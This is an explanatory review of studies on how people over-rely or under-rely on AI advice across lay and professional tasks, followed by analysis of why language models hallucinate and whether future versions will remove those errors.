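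The researchers recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting, then used a clustering program to find patterns associated with high or low over-reliance. While planning the trip, people who kept more of the errors pasted text five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and didn't edit it. People who kept fewer errors pasted text one to three times a minute and sometimes revised it. Careful users also tended to read the task on their own first. When ranking survival equipment, they read the chatbot's answer and then placed several items without looking back at it, while people who over-relied heavily returned to it for each item.

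Some participants suspected that the chatbot's ranking was wrong but accepted it anyway. They paused to question the same chatbot that had made the error, then accepted its reasons. One wrote that after a discussion about why they disagreed, "it convinced me."

These patterns are weaker evidence than a randomized comparison. The pattern of pausing and then accepting the chatbot's reasons appeared in only nine people, and Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a model that predicts over-reliance. Copying also partly overlaps with the outcome, since anyone who pastes a paragraph unchanged keeps all its errors. The score is the share of planted errors left in the finished work, so someone who writes a very short summary will score well without noticing any errors. It also doesn't count true statements that people wrongly removed, so it can't show whether careful users were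 better at finding errors or just used less of the chatbot's text.

The conditions encouraged people to rely on the chatbot. The researchers designed the tasks so that participants would need its help to finish in 15 minutes, and told them to use it and to take the work seriously or risk lower pay. Someone planning a real trip could spend an evening on it, and would lose money if they arrived expecting the wrong admission price.

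### A month of correct advice

Relying on AI could also do harm over time if people lose the skills they need to notice its errors. In a study at the MIT Media Lab, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) tested for such a loss. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. In each session they judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again, then judged new items alone.

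This chatbot argued for the right answer, unlike the others in this section. People's accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points after the discussions. They changed their minds in 81% of the conversations they began with a wrong answer, and kept their view in 99% of those they began with a right one.

The unaided results are harder to interpret. When people judged new items right after using the chatbot, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session. Their accuracy on items judged at the start of each session, before using the chatbot, fell by only 6.8 points. The uncertainty range for that smaller drop runs from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7, so there may have been no lasting loss.

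In *Your brain on AI*, Conner-Simons writes that by week four people were 15% worse at spotting fake news without AI than they had been before, though about a quarter felt they had improved. But the 15-point drop compares two tests that were both taken right after a session with the chatbot. The 6.8-point drop is a fairer measure of lasting skill loss because it leaves out the chatbot's immediate effects. The MIT News comparison to calculators weakening people's arithmetic also goes further than the data.

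In the tests after the chatbot sessions, however, accuracy on fake items fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items hardly changed. A growing tendency to call everything real doesn't seem to explain this, because it should also have raised accuracy on real items. Rani and colleagues suggest short-term dependence on the chatbot or mental fatigue as possible causes. The study had no group that did the same sessions without AI, so it can't separate these explanations or rule out boredom.

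### How closely planted errors resemble real ones

The five studies differ in how often the advice was wrong and in what they compared it with.

| Study | Wrong advice | Comparison without AI | True and false claims mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave | About half | Separate group or single puzzles | No |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Nearly all | Separate group | No |
| Yazan and colleagues | Half | None | No, but near misses |
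| Liu and colleagues | 11 errors in the summary, 20 for the trip | Ranking task only | Yes, in the summary and trip tasks |
| Rani and colleagues | None | Same people, before and after | No |

Current tools are wrong far less often than the chatbots in the first three rows. Oumi found that about 9% of Google's AI Overviews were incorrect, even on SimpleQA's difficult questions. Yazan and colleagues had trouble finding questions that a chatbot would answer incorrectly. They had planned to use questions that earlier models had failed, but newer models could answer most of them, so the researchers wrote five of the six themselves.

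A high error rate makes relying on AI look worse than it usually is. If a chatbot were wrong on 5% of Shaw and Nave's puzzles and people used it as they did in the first experiment, they would solve about 69% of the puzzles, compared with 46% without it. In 100 consultations, they would accept about four wrong answers instead of 40. Shaw and Nave say that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice.

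A better chatbot gives fewer wrong answers, but people could accept a larger share of them. Someone who sees a chatbot fail on every second puzzle has a good reason to become suspicious that someone who sees it fail once a month lacks. The low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of the targets they search for when those targets are rare, suggests the same. An experiment with a 50% error rate may therefore overstate the total number of errors people accept and understate the share they accept.

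None of the five studies tested this by giving different groups different error rates. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the number of wrong answers each person saw varied by chance, but seven puzzles are too few to learn much about a tool that is wrong 2% of the time.

Low stakes also make careless answers more reasonable. Checking that a 10-cent ball and a $1.10 bat cost $1.20 takes a few seconds, so skipping the check is hard to excuse if the answer matters. But in Shaw and Nave's first experiment a wrong answer cost nothing, and in Lijo's model a user who loses nothing by missing an error shouldn't check at all. Payments of 10 or 20 cents made people somewhat more careful. We can only guess how much more careful they would be about their own medicine, and a patient who wanted to check might not know how.

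Planted errors may also be unrepresentative of the errors chatbots make in real use. Shaw and Nave's chatbot made the mistakes that people already tend to make, and Liu and colleagues' chatbot never changed its answer, whereas a real one will often correct itself when a user objects. Natural errors would avoid both problems. Rani and colleagues found some while preparing their study, when their chatbot misjudged six of 55 news items (11%), but they removed those items before the participants arrived.

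## Experiments with professionals

A radiologist who gets a wrong suggestion about a mammogram can check it against years of training, while most people who get a wrong answer about the colour of a uniform in a film have no comparable knowledge to draw on. Experts may already know the right answer or recognize the kind of case in which a tool tends to fail. But tools for professionals are usually right, so experts have good reason to trust them and few chances to practise catching their errors.

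### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua tested whether people do worse work when their AI is better. He hired 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and chose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' maths, so he knew which candidates met the standard.

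One group of recruiters worked without AI. The other groups got AI recommendations that were right for about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of candidates, and Dell'Acqua told each group its accuracy rate. The first 12 applications were practice, and recruiters got feedback after each decision. The results come from the other 32. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy.

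Each AI's figure in the table is the average of the group without AI plus that AI's estimated effect. The last column measures both correctness and confidence, on a scale from 1 for an extremely confident wrong decision to 10 for an extremely confident right one.

| Accuracy of the AI | Recommendations followed | Seconds per application | Right decisions | Score including confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
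| No AI | – | 20.2 | 72.3% | 7.08 |
| About 75% | 53% | 30.2 | 75.4% | 7.37 |
| About 85% | 74% | 18.8 | 74.4% | 7.16 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 18.8 | 84.8% | 7.84 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, but they didn't clearly open more of the candidates' details. The effect on accuracy was much weaker, and the one-point difference in right decisions between the two groups could easily be chance. Recruiters with the 75% AI were ahead only on the score that includes confidence, and that difference was borderline statistically significant. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* describes the results as "clear and striking", which is fair for the time spent but not for accuracy.

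Dell'Acqua's theory, like Lijo's checking model, predicts that people make less effort as AI improves. To keep the mathematics simple, Dell'Acqua also assumes that a recruiter who makes the effort is always right. Decisions are then perfect with a useless AI, because recruiters do their own work, and with a perfect AI, but anything in between lets some mistakes through. Real recruiters working without AI, however, made the wrong decision on 28% of candidates.

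The averages in the table allow a rough estimate of over-reliance because each decision was yes or no, so rejecting a wrong recommendation always gave the right answer. With the 85% AI, recruiters accepted about 48% of the wrong recommendations and 78% of the right ones. With the 75% AI, they accepted about 5% of the wrong ones and 69% of the right ones. The 5% is implausibly low. If recruiters had never seen the 75% AI's recommendations, and their errors were unrelated to the AI's, they would still have agreed with it on about 61% of candidates, which is more than the 53% in the table. But even if the true figure were several times higher than 5%, recruiters with the 85% AI would have accepted a larger share of wrong recommendations.

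Recruiters who called themselves experienced relied more on their own judgment, which didn't always help. They gained more than other recruiters from the 75%-accurate AI (0.29 points against 0.12 on the score that includes confidence). They gained less from the near-perfect AI because they overruled it more often (their accuracy rose by 11 percentage points, against 17 for the others). Both differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

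#### Whether the recruiters should have been there

The recruiters rejected right recommendations more often than they accepted wrong ones. By the same rough estimate, out of every 100 decisions with the 85% AI, they rejected 18 right recommendations and accepted 7 wrong ones. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that this AI would have been right on 85% of candidates by itself, so the recruiters lowered its accuracy by more than ten points. Recruiters with the 75% AI did about as well as that AI would have done alone. Collins concludes that firms should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them alert.

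He is right about this task. But firms often keep a recruiter for other reasons, such as spotting applicants who have written their CVs to fool the software. None of Dell'Acqua's candidates had done this, so the experiment couldn't measure how much an alert recruiter helps when the software has been fooled.

Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. The descriptions of the two AIs differed in several phrases as well as the percentage, so it is impossible to tell which difference changed the recruiters' behaviour. For instance, the better AI was said to have made "a few" mistakes and the worse one "some". Collins is more optimistic about the results for time and effort, for which the evidence is stronger.

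### Consultants and a task chosen to defeat GPT-4

In a better-known experiment in 2023, researchers gave GPT-4 to management consultants. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) summarizes the results for 758 people at Boston Consulting Group. With GPT-4, those working on a new product and its launch finished 12% more of the subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher.

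Other participants had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most potential. The researchers designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without substantial guidance. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interview notes contained details that changed how a careful reader would interpret the figures.

| Consultants | Chose the right brand | Time compared with no AI |
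|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | – |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 18% less |
| GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it | 60% | 30% less |

On average, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those without it. The introduction to writing prompts didn't prevent this drop and may have made it larger, although the difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance. Most consultants without AI solved the case, so the problem was within their ability.

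Consultants with GPT-4 also gave more convincing wrong answers. Graders who didn't know the right brand scored each recommendation for how clear, coherent and persuasive it was. Consultants with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, even among those who had chosen the wrong brand. A manager who judged the recommendations by the quality of the argument would therefore have had more trouble spotting errors in the AI-assisted ones.

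The consultants had more at stake than Lijo suggests. The firm told supervisors about the top 20% of performers, and the bottom 5% lost a form of recognition that counts towards the annual bonus. These stakes were smaller than losing a client, but much larger than the 10 or 20 cents per answer that participants earned in some experiments with the public.

The 19 points come from a single case that the researchers picked because GPT-4 failed it. The result shows how much harm one hidden failure can do, but not how often consultants encounter such failures, which a firm would need to know to decide whether GPT-4 helped it overall.

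### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions used BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and 12 of the 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, includes the results. The last column of the table combines the cases with correct and wrong suggestions.

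| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong | Right on all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Someone who copied every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time, and only the very experienced radiologists did even slightly better. When a suggestion was wrong, experience roughly doubled a radiologist's chance of giving the right category, but the very experienced still got more than half of these cases wrong.

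The drop from about 80% exaggerates how much harm the wrong suggestions did. It compares readings with a wrong suggestion to readings with a right one, and the right suggestions probably prevented some mistakes. Without any suggestions, accuracy would presumably have been between the two figures. An error rate of 30% is also far above what a hospital would accept in a real tool.

Experience gave better protection against AI errors in a small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked at scans with and without an AI that marked possible aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. On scans where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers gave the all-clear in 63% of readings without AI and 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60% to 47%. For very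 experienced readers, it was 63% both times. With only three readers at each level, one unusually careful expert could have greatly affected this result.

Radiologists may also find a false mark easier to reject than a wrong category, because a mark gives them a specific place on the scan to check.

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes similar results for other images. Clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed wrong advice even after researchers had told them the system was unreliable. In pathology, an AI assistant improved readers' overall performance but led them to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases.

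### Doctors using language models

A language model can name a diagnosis and also give reasons for it. Van Zyl cites a randomized trial in which physicians showed automation bias when a leading model gave them wrong advice. According to Sánchez, these physicians had training in AI literacy, so general knowledge of what AI gets wrong wasn't enough to protect them. Sánchez cautions that single studies of this kind don't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

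*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured both how much an AI assistant helps doctors and how much it misleads them. Thirteen family doctors in the Madrid region held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients, using 40 cases that the researchers chose for their difficulty. In 140 of the consultations, the doctor could see suggestions from an assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o models and followed a live transcript. In the other 120, the assistant produced suggestions that the doctor never saw.

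Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, the correct diagnosis was on the list in 62.3% of consultations without the assistant and 74.6% with it. The gain over ordinary practice may be smaller, because the doctors without AI couldn't look anything up. The researchers' affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. Unlike the recruiters and consultants with good AI, these doctors took about 35 seconds longer per consultation when they used the assistant.

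The hidden suggestions are the most useful part of the design because they show how often doctors would have reached the AI's diagnosis without seeing it. The table gives the share of consultations in which the doctor's first diagnosis matched the AI's suggestion.

| Assistant's suggestion | Doctor saw it | Doctor didn't see it | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) | 18 |
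| Wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) | 17 |

Doctors who couldn't see the wrong suggestion still made the same mistake 40% of the time, presumably because the same symptoms misled them. Doctors who saw it made the mistake 17 percentage points more often, but Cusacovich and colleagues acknowledge that this difference could be due to chance.

If the two differences are accurate, seeing a suggestion made doctors more likely to agree with it by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. In that case, the assistant helped because it was right more often than wrong, and the doctors were no better at telling which suggestions to accept. Mishra and colleagues found a similar pattern among people judging the prices of used cars.

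The assistant seemed to help most on the hardest quarter of cases, where accuracy rose by 44 points. On the easiest quarter, accuracy fell by 8 points. Both figures are probably too large, because the researchers ranked the cases by how well doctors without AI had done on them, with an average of only three such consultations per case. A case that three doctors happened to get wrong would count as hard, and the next doctors would probably do better on it even without AI. Likewise, a case that all three happened to get right would look easier than it was.

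### Teachers reviewing harsh and lenient marks

The experiments with recruiters, consultants and doctors compared AI advice with no advice, or with better or worse AI advice. But people may also accept a colleague's mistakes too readily. *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether an AI label makes people more likely to accept mistakes. The researchers asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a mark of 5 out of 10, and told some that a colleague had given it and others that an AI had.

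The mark was always wrong by three points. The pupil deserved 8 in the harsh version, with four of five answers right, and 2 in the lenient version, with one right. A list beside the exercise showed which answers were right, so teachers could work out the fair mark without knowing the subject.

| Average distance from the fair mark | "Colleague" | "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Mark too harsh | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
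| Mark too lenient | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

The AI label made a clear difference only when the mark was too harsh. After the researchers adjusted for teachers' backgrounds, the distance from the fair mark was 0.3 points greater with the AI label, an increase of 22%. Without that adjustment, the averages differed by 0.2 points, or about 14%.

Most of the error that teachers left uncorrected had little to do with AI. Even when they thought a colleague had given the harsh mark, their own marks were on average 1.4 points away from the fair one, nearly half of the original three-point error. Some may have disagreed that every right answer was worth two points, or hesitated to change anyone's mark by much. They also had little incentive to mark carefully, since the reward was a donation of 50 euro cents to charity for each completed survey.

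The effect of the AI label did not differ significantly with teachers' years of experience. It was clear among teachers under 51, those with a postgraduate degree, those who taught humanities and those who felt confident with technology, but not among their counterparts. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou warns that teachers who lead the move to AI may be the worst at spotting its mistakes. The evidence for this is weak, because the ranges of uncertainty for some of these groups overlap, and her paper advises caution about the comparisons.

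Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers see a strict AI as competent but not a lenient one. That may be true, but they asked teachers to rate the AI after the teachers had chosen their own mark. A teacher who had just left a harsh mark unchanged might have rated the AI as competent to justify that decision.

### When professionals give AI too little weight

The recruiters with the 85% AI lost more accuracy by rejecting correct recommendations than by accepting wrong ones, and other experiments have found the same tendency. In Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, the economist Alex Moehring describes a study in which more than 225 radiologists read chest X-rays with an AI that was more accurate than about three-quarters of them, so most would have improved by copying it. The AI's assessments moved the radiologists' own assessments closer to the AI's but had no effect on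 their average accuracy.

The average combined two opposite effects. Seeing the AI's assessment made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident, especially that a patient did not have a disease, but less accurate when it was uncertain. Moehring explains that this happened because radiologists gave the AI's assessment too little weight and treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

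Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and thinks pneumonia is 70% likely, and the AI also gives 70% because of the same shadow. The AI's answer adds no new evidence, so the estimate should stay at 70%. If the radiologist had put the chance of pneumonia at 50% before seeing the shadow, counting the two opinions as separate evidence would raise the estimate to 84%.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) also found that people relied too little on AI in fact-checking. Untrained online participants judged whether statements were true, with the help of GPT-4o's probability estimates. When the estimate was close to 0% or 100%, participants would have been right more often if they had followed it. The researchers attribute nearly all of this under-reliance to people's overconfidence in their own information, and very little to distrust of the AI. Participants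 also made less effort when the AI was confident, as Dell'Acqua's theory predicts, but this did little harm to their judgments.

The best arrangement was to let the AI decide the statements it was confident about and give people the rest. Once the researchers did this, showing people the AI's estimates for the remaining statements added almost nothing. They estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, people would still be given some of the statements, but the combination would be barely more accurate than the model alone. This supports Collins's view of simple prediction tasks, although a task with a yes-or-no answer and a reliable probability is much easier to divide up than a consultant's report.

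Doctors have also failed to benefit from a strong language model. In a randomized trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with access must have overlooked, rejected or never asked for much of the correct reasoning that GPT-4 could produce.

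### How average performance can rise while more AI errors get through

The best evidence that AI can help professionals comes from Swedish breast screening. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported the final results of a trial in which about 106,000 women were randomly assigned to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. Sensitivity here means the share of cancers found at screening, out of those found then or before the next screening was due. Sánchez reports that it was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% with standard reading, with no increase in false alarms and 44% less reading work. Because the trial was large, involved real patients and had no planted errors, it is a much better guide to the overall effect of a good tool than Dratsch's experiment.

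For every 100,000 women screened, radiologists found about 640 cancers with AI and 500 without it. Before the next screening, about 155 more cancers came to light in the AI group and 176 in the group without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Sensitivity therefore rose mostly because radiologists found more cancers at screening, and only slightly because fewer appeared later. Some of the extra cancers may have grown too slowly ever to cause harm, but the trial didn't measure this or deaths from breast cancer.

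AI also helped in colonoscopy. In one randomized trial, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and 40.4% when they did not. But routine use may weaken doctors' own skills. In another study, the adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after clinics began using AI routinely. That study compared two periods rather than randomized groups, so other changes at the clinics could explain the fall.

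Results like the Swedish ones are compatible with Dratsch's. Suppose doctors read 1,000 X-rays and are right 80% of the time without AI. The AI gets 950 right and 50 wrong. If a right suggestion raises the doctors' accuracy to 92% and a wrong one lowers it to 30%, they read 889 X-rays correctly with AI, compared with 800 without it.

| | X-rays | Doctors right without AI | Doctors right with AI |
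|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 950 | 760 | 874 |
| AI wrong | 50 | 40 | 15 |
| All | 1,000 | 800 (80.0%) | 889 (88.9%) |

In this example, a trial would show that AI raised accuracy by almost nine points, while an experiment that looked only at the AI's errors would show that accuracy fell by 50 points. Both results would be correct. AI raises the doctors' accuracy by 12 points on cases it gets right and lowers it by 50 on cases it gets wrong, so it improves their average as long as it is wrong on fewer than about 19% of cases (12/62). If it were wrong on 30%, as in Dratsch's experiment, the same doctors' accuracy would fall from 80% to about 73%.

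Without AI, the doctors make 200 errors, 10 of them on X-rays that the AI also gets wrong. With AI, they make 111 errors, 35 of them on those X-rays. A second doctor using the same AI would probably make many of the same 35 errors, so a second opinion would catch a smaller share of errors than it would without AI.

Which patients benefit from AI depends on which X-rays it gets wrong. If the 50 X-rays it gets wrong were spread at random, every patient would have a better chance of a correct diagnosis with AI. But if all 50 showed a rare tumour that the AI always overlooks, doctors would find 40 of those tumours without AI and only 15 with it, even though their average accuracy would be higher with AI.

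## What the claim that the next version will fix the errors assumes

A hospital whose AI misreads 50 of every 1,000 X-rays can reasonably hope that next year's model will misread fewer. Several people in the AI industry have gone further and predicted when such errors would stop being a problem.

### Four dated predictions

In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, predicted that language models' hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025." The scientist Gary Marcus offered to bet him $25,000 that they wouldn't be. In *AI gets accurate*, Crovitz quotes Marcus as saying that Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" as still being wrong 20% of the time. By that definition the prediction was nearly right. When broadcasters tested free AI assistants in mid-2025, 20% of the answers about news had significant accuracy problems. But few people who heard "largely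 eliminated" would have expected one answer in five to have a serious fault.

The same month, a professor in India who was using AI to invent recipes asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about hallucinated ingredients. *Tech experts are starting to doubt…* (O'Brien, 2023) reports that Altman expected to get the problem to "a much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years. Something like that." By then, Altman added, "we won't still talk about these." Models have improved a great deal since, so the first prediction holds up fairly well, but the second was wrong because people still talk about hallucinations.

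Raza Habib, co-founder of the software company Humanloop, was asked in April 2024 how long it would take to solve the problem of these errors and answered "Within a year." He told a Fortune conference that models have well-calibrated confidence until developers train them on human preferences, so developers only have to preserve that calibration. He also thought AI could be useful without a complete solution, because people already cope with imperfect tools such as search engines.

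In *AI Hallucinations on the Decline*, the usability expert Jakob Nielsen plotted the hallucination rates of 72 models on one test against their release dates. The rates fell by about 3 percentage points a year, and the trend line reached zero in February 2027. He warned that such a line is "not a true predictor of the future" and that the last edge cases are always harder than people think. Still, he expected hallucinations to be insignificant in most fields by that date, and advised companies to start building products that current models couldn't yet support.

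Nielsen was right to be cautious about the line. If it continued for another year, the hallucination rate would be minus 3%, so the decline has to slow down at some point. He also plotted the rates against model size and again got a date of around 2027. The second plot adds little support, because both plots use the same test and newer models tend to be larger.

### Five assumptions

Before "the next version will fix it" becomes a good reason to worry less about errors, five things have to be true:

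- The remaining errors resemble the ones that earlier versions fixed.
- Errors are independent, so a question that defeats one run, model or version is no more likely than any other to defeat the next.
- The error rate keeps falling as fast as it has so far.
- People keep giving AI the same tasks.
- Fewer errors mean less harm.

### What causes errors and what would remove them

Some errors should disappear as models improve, while others need a different remedy.

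| Cause | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | A sum that comes out right four times in five | Several runs, keeping the most common answer |
| Systematic error | The same misreading of a question on every run | A better model or a different method |
| Rare facts | A little-known scientist's birthday | A reliable source, or "I don't know" |
| Changed facts | The name of a newly elected pope | An up-to-date search |
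| Unclear requests | A question about "phones" that means landlines | Asking the user what they meant |
| Faulty sources | A myth that many websites repeat | Better sources, or training against known myths |
| Guessing that tests reward | An exact date when the model has no idea | Tests that give credit for "I don't know" |

The rows overlap, since a rare fact can also lead to a guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains several of these causes by dividing training into two stages.

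In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that the resulting "base model" will make errors even if every sentence in that collection is true. To produce only valid statements, a model must, in effect, be able to tell them from invalid ones. Spelling has patterns that make this possible, but birthdays don't. Under their assumptions, a base model's error rate is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements as valid or invalid.

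The share of facts that appear only once in the training text gives an estimate of the minimum error rate for facts without a pattern. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The estimate builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. For example, if many of the species in a fishing net turn up only once, the sea probably contains many more that the net didn't catch.

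The researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. It also said that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, when it contains one. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and counted correctly. The miscount supports the optimists, because a new method fixed it, but a model couldn't work out Kalai's birthday by reasoning better.

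In the second stage, developers train the model to be useful, and they could teach it to admit what it doesn't know. Like Artificial Analysis, Kalai and colleagues argue that tests discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave at most partial credit. They propose including in each question the penalty for a mistake and how confident the model should be before it answers. Search doesn't completely solve the problem, because a model can still raise its score by guessing when a search finds nothing useful.

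Their analysis also weakens Habib's argument. Good calibration could help a model answer "I don't know" at the right times, but it wouldn't supply the missing answer, such as the birthday someone needed.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

The linguist Emily Bender told O'Brien, "This isn't fixable," but Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers would never hallucinate if it answered only the questions those covered, such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and said "I don't know" to everything else.

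This disproves the claim that every language model must hallucinate, but most people would find the program nearly useless. It is much less clear how rarely a broad assistant could be wrong while still answering most questions. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) considers a model that has to remember facts scattered at random among far more plausible falsehoods. If its memory is limited, it will tend to accept many of the falsehoods as facts, even if it is allowed to abstain. A model that can look facts up has less need to remember them, so this limit matters most for answers from memory.

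Whether hallucinations are inevitable also depends on what counts as one. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier mathematical framework, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, defines hallucination without reference to truth. If a model trained only on Wikipedia made a true statement that wasn't in Wikipedia, the framework would count it as a hallucination. A proof that hallucinations in this sense are unavoidable wouldn't mean that users must accept false statements.

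### Whether the remaining errors resemble the old ones

Larger models have learned many facts that smaller ones lacked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) examined whether larger models are also good at retrieving those facts. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the text leading up to the fact and checked whether it could supply the rest. Then they asked ordinary questions in both directions, such as where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

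In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not stored fell from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. But they failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts when they had to answer without reasoning first, and still failed on 11% to 12% with reasoning.

The definitions account for part of this gap. A model had "stored" a fact if it passed either of two tests, but "knew" it only if it could answer all four questions about it. The definitions can't easily explain why rare facts were so much harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages, close to the 99.5% from the most-visited. Without reasoning, it could recall only 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-visited pages, compared with 84.6% of those from the most-visited.

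The remaining errors therefore differ from many of the earlier ones, and adding more facts to the model won't do much to fix them. They may still be fixable, since letting the leading models reason before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they otherwise missed. But past progress in storing facts is a poor guide to how quickly models will get better at retrieving them.

### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

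Suppose someone asks three models, five times each, how many paracetamol tablets an adult may take in a day. The right answer is eight.

| Model | Answers | Average | Bias squared | Variance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 12 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| C | 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 | 12 | 16 | 2 | 18 |

Systematic error appears as bias, which is the distance between a model's average answer and the truth. Random error appears as variance, which measures how widely the answers spread around their average. The average squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance, so model C's 18 is made up of a squared bias of 16 and a variance of 2.

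Averaging A's five answers gives the right limit, but averaging B's or C's gives 12 tablets. More runs of B or C wouldn't help, because combining *E* independent runs divides the variance by *E* and leaves the bias unchanged.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured this split in Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. The researchers usually ran each question at least 30 times, then calculated how much of the total error came from variance.

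That share rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hard questions take longer, which explains some of the rise. But the share was also higher in longer attempts at the same question than in shorter ones, even though both were about equally accurate.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy general-knowledge questions, a larger share of their remaining errors was systematic. On the hardest questions, the share of errors that were random stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. Someone who asks a large model an everyday question twice may therefore get the same mistake both times, while repeated runs look more promising for hard problems.

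The researchers combined up to 32 runs of o4-mini on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. This reduced the variance as the formula predicts and left the bias unchanged. The method suits multiple-choice questions much better than most office work. A long report has no obvious average, and an AI agent can't average several versions of an email it has already sent. The models also date from 2025, and a larger model in the same family isn't the same as a later version.

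The question about Kalai's birthday doesn't fit either category exactly. DeepSeek-V3's answers varied, but none was right, so choosing the most common one wouldn't have helped. A user who saw the answers vary would at least have had reason to doubt them.

Repeating a question may not reveal a systematic error, because the model can give the same wrong answer each time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs by 53 graduate students, who asked a model each question 50 times. On GPQA, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the results, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. On 28% of the questions, it was consistently wrong for every student who tried them. In the same comparison, the figure for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini was 14%. Both are old models, and they answered without step-by-step reasoning in these runs. When students told the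 mini model to reason, the share of its consistent answers that were wrong fell from 39% to 28%.

### Errors that different models share

Asking another company's model seems a better check than asking the same one twice, but how much it helps depends on how often the two models are wrong on the same questions. If one model is wrong on 10% of questions and another on 5%, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.5%. If the better model fails only on questions the other also gets wrong, both will be wrong on 5%.

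*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even if they came from different companies. Models from the same company shared more still, so a company's next version may well repeat many of its current version's mistakes.

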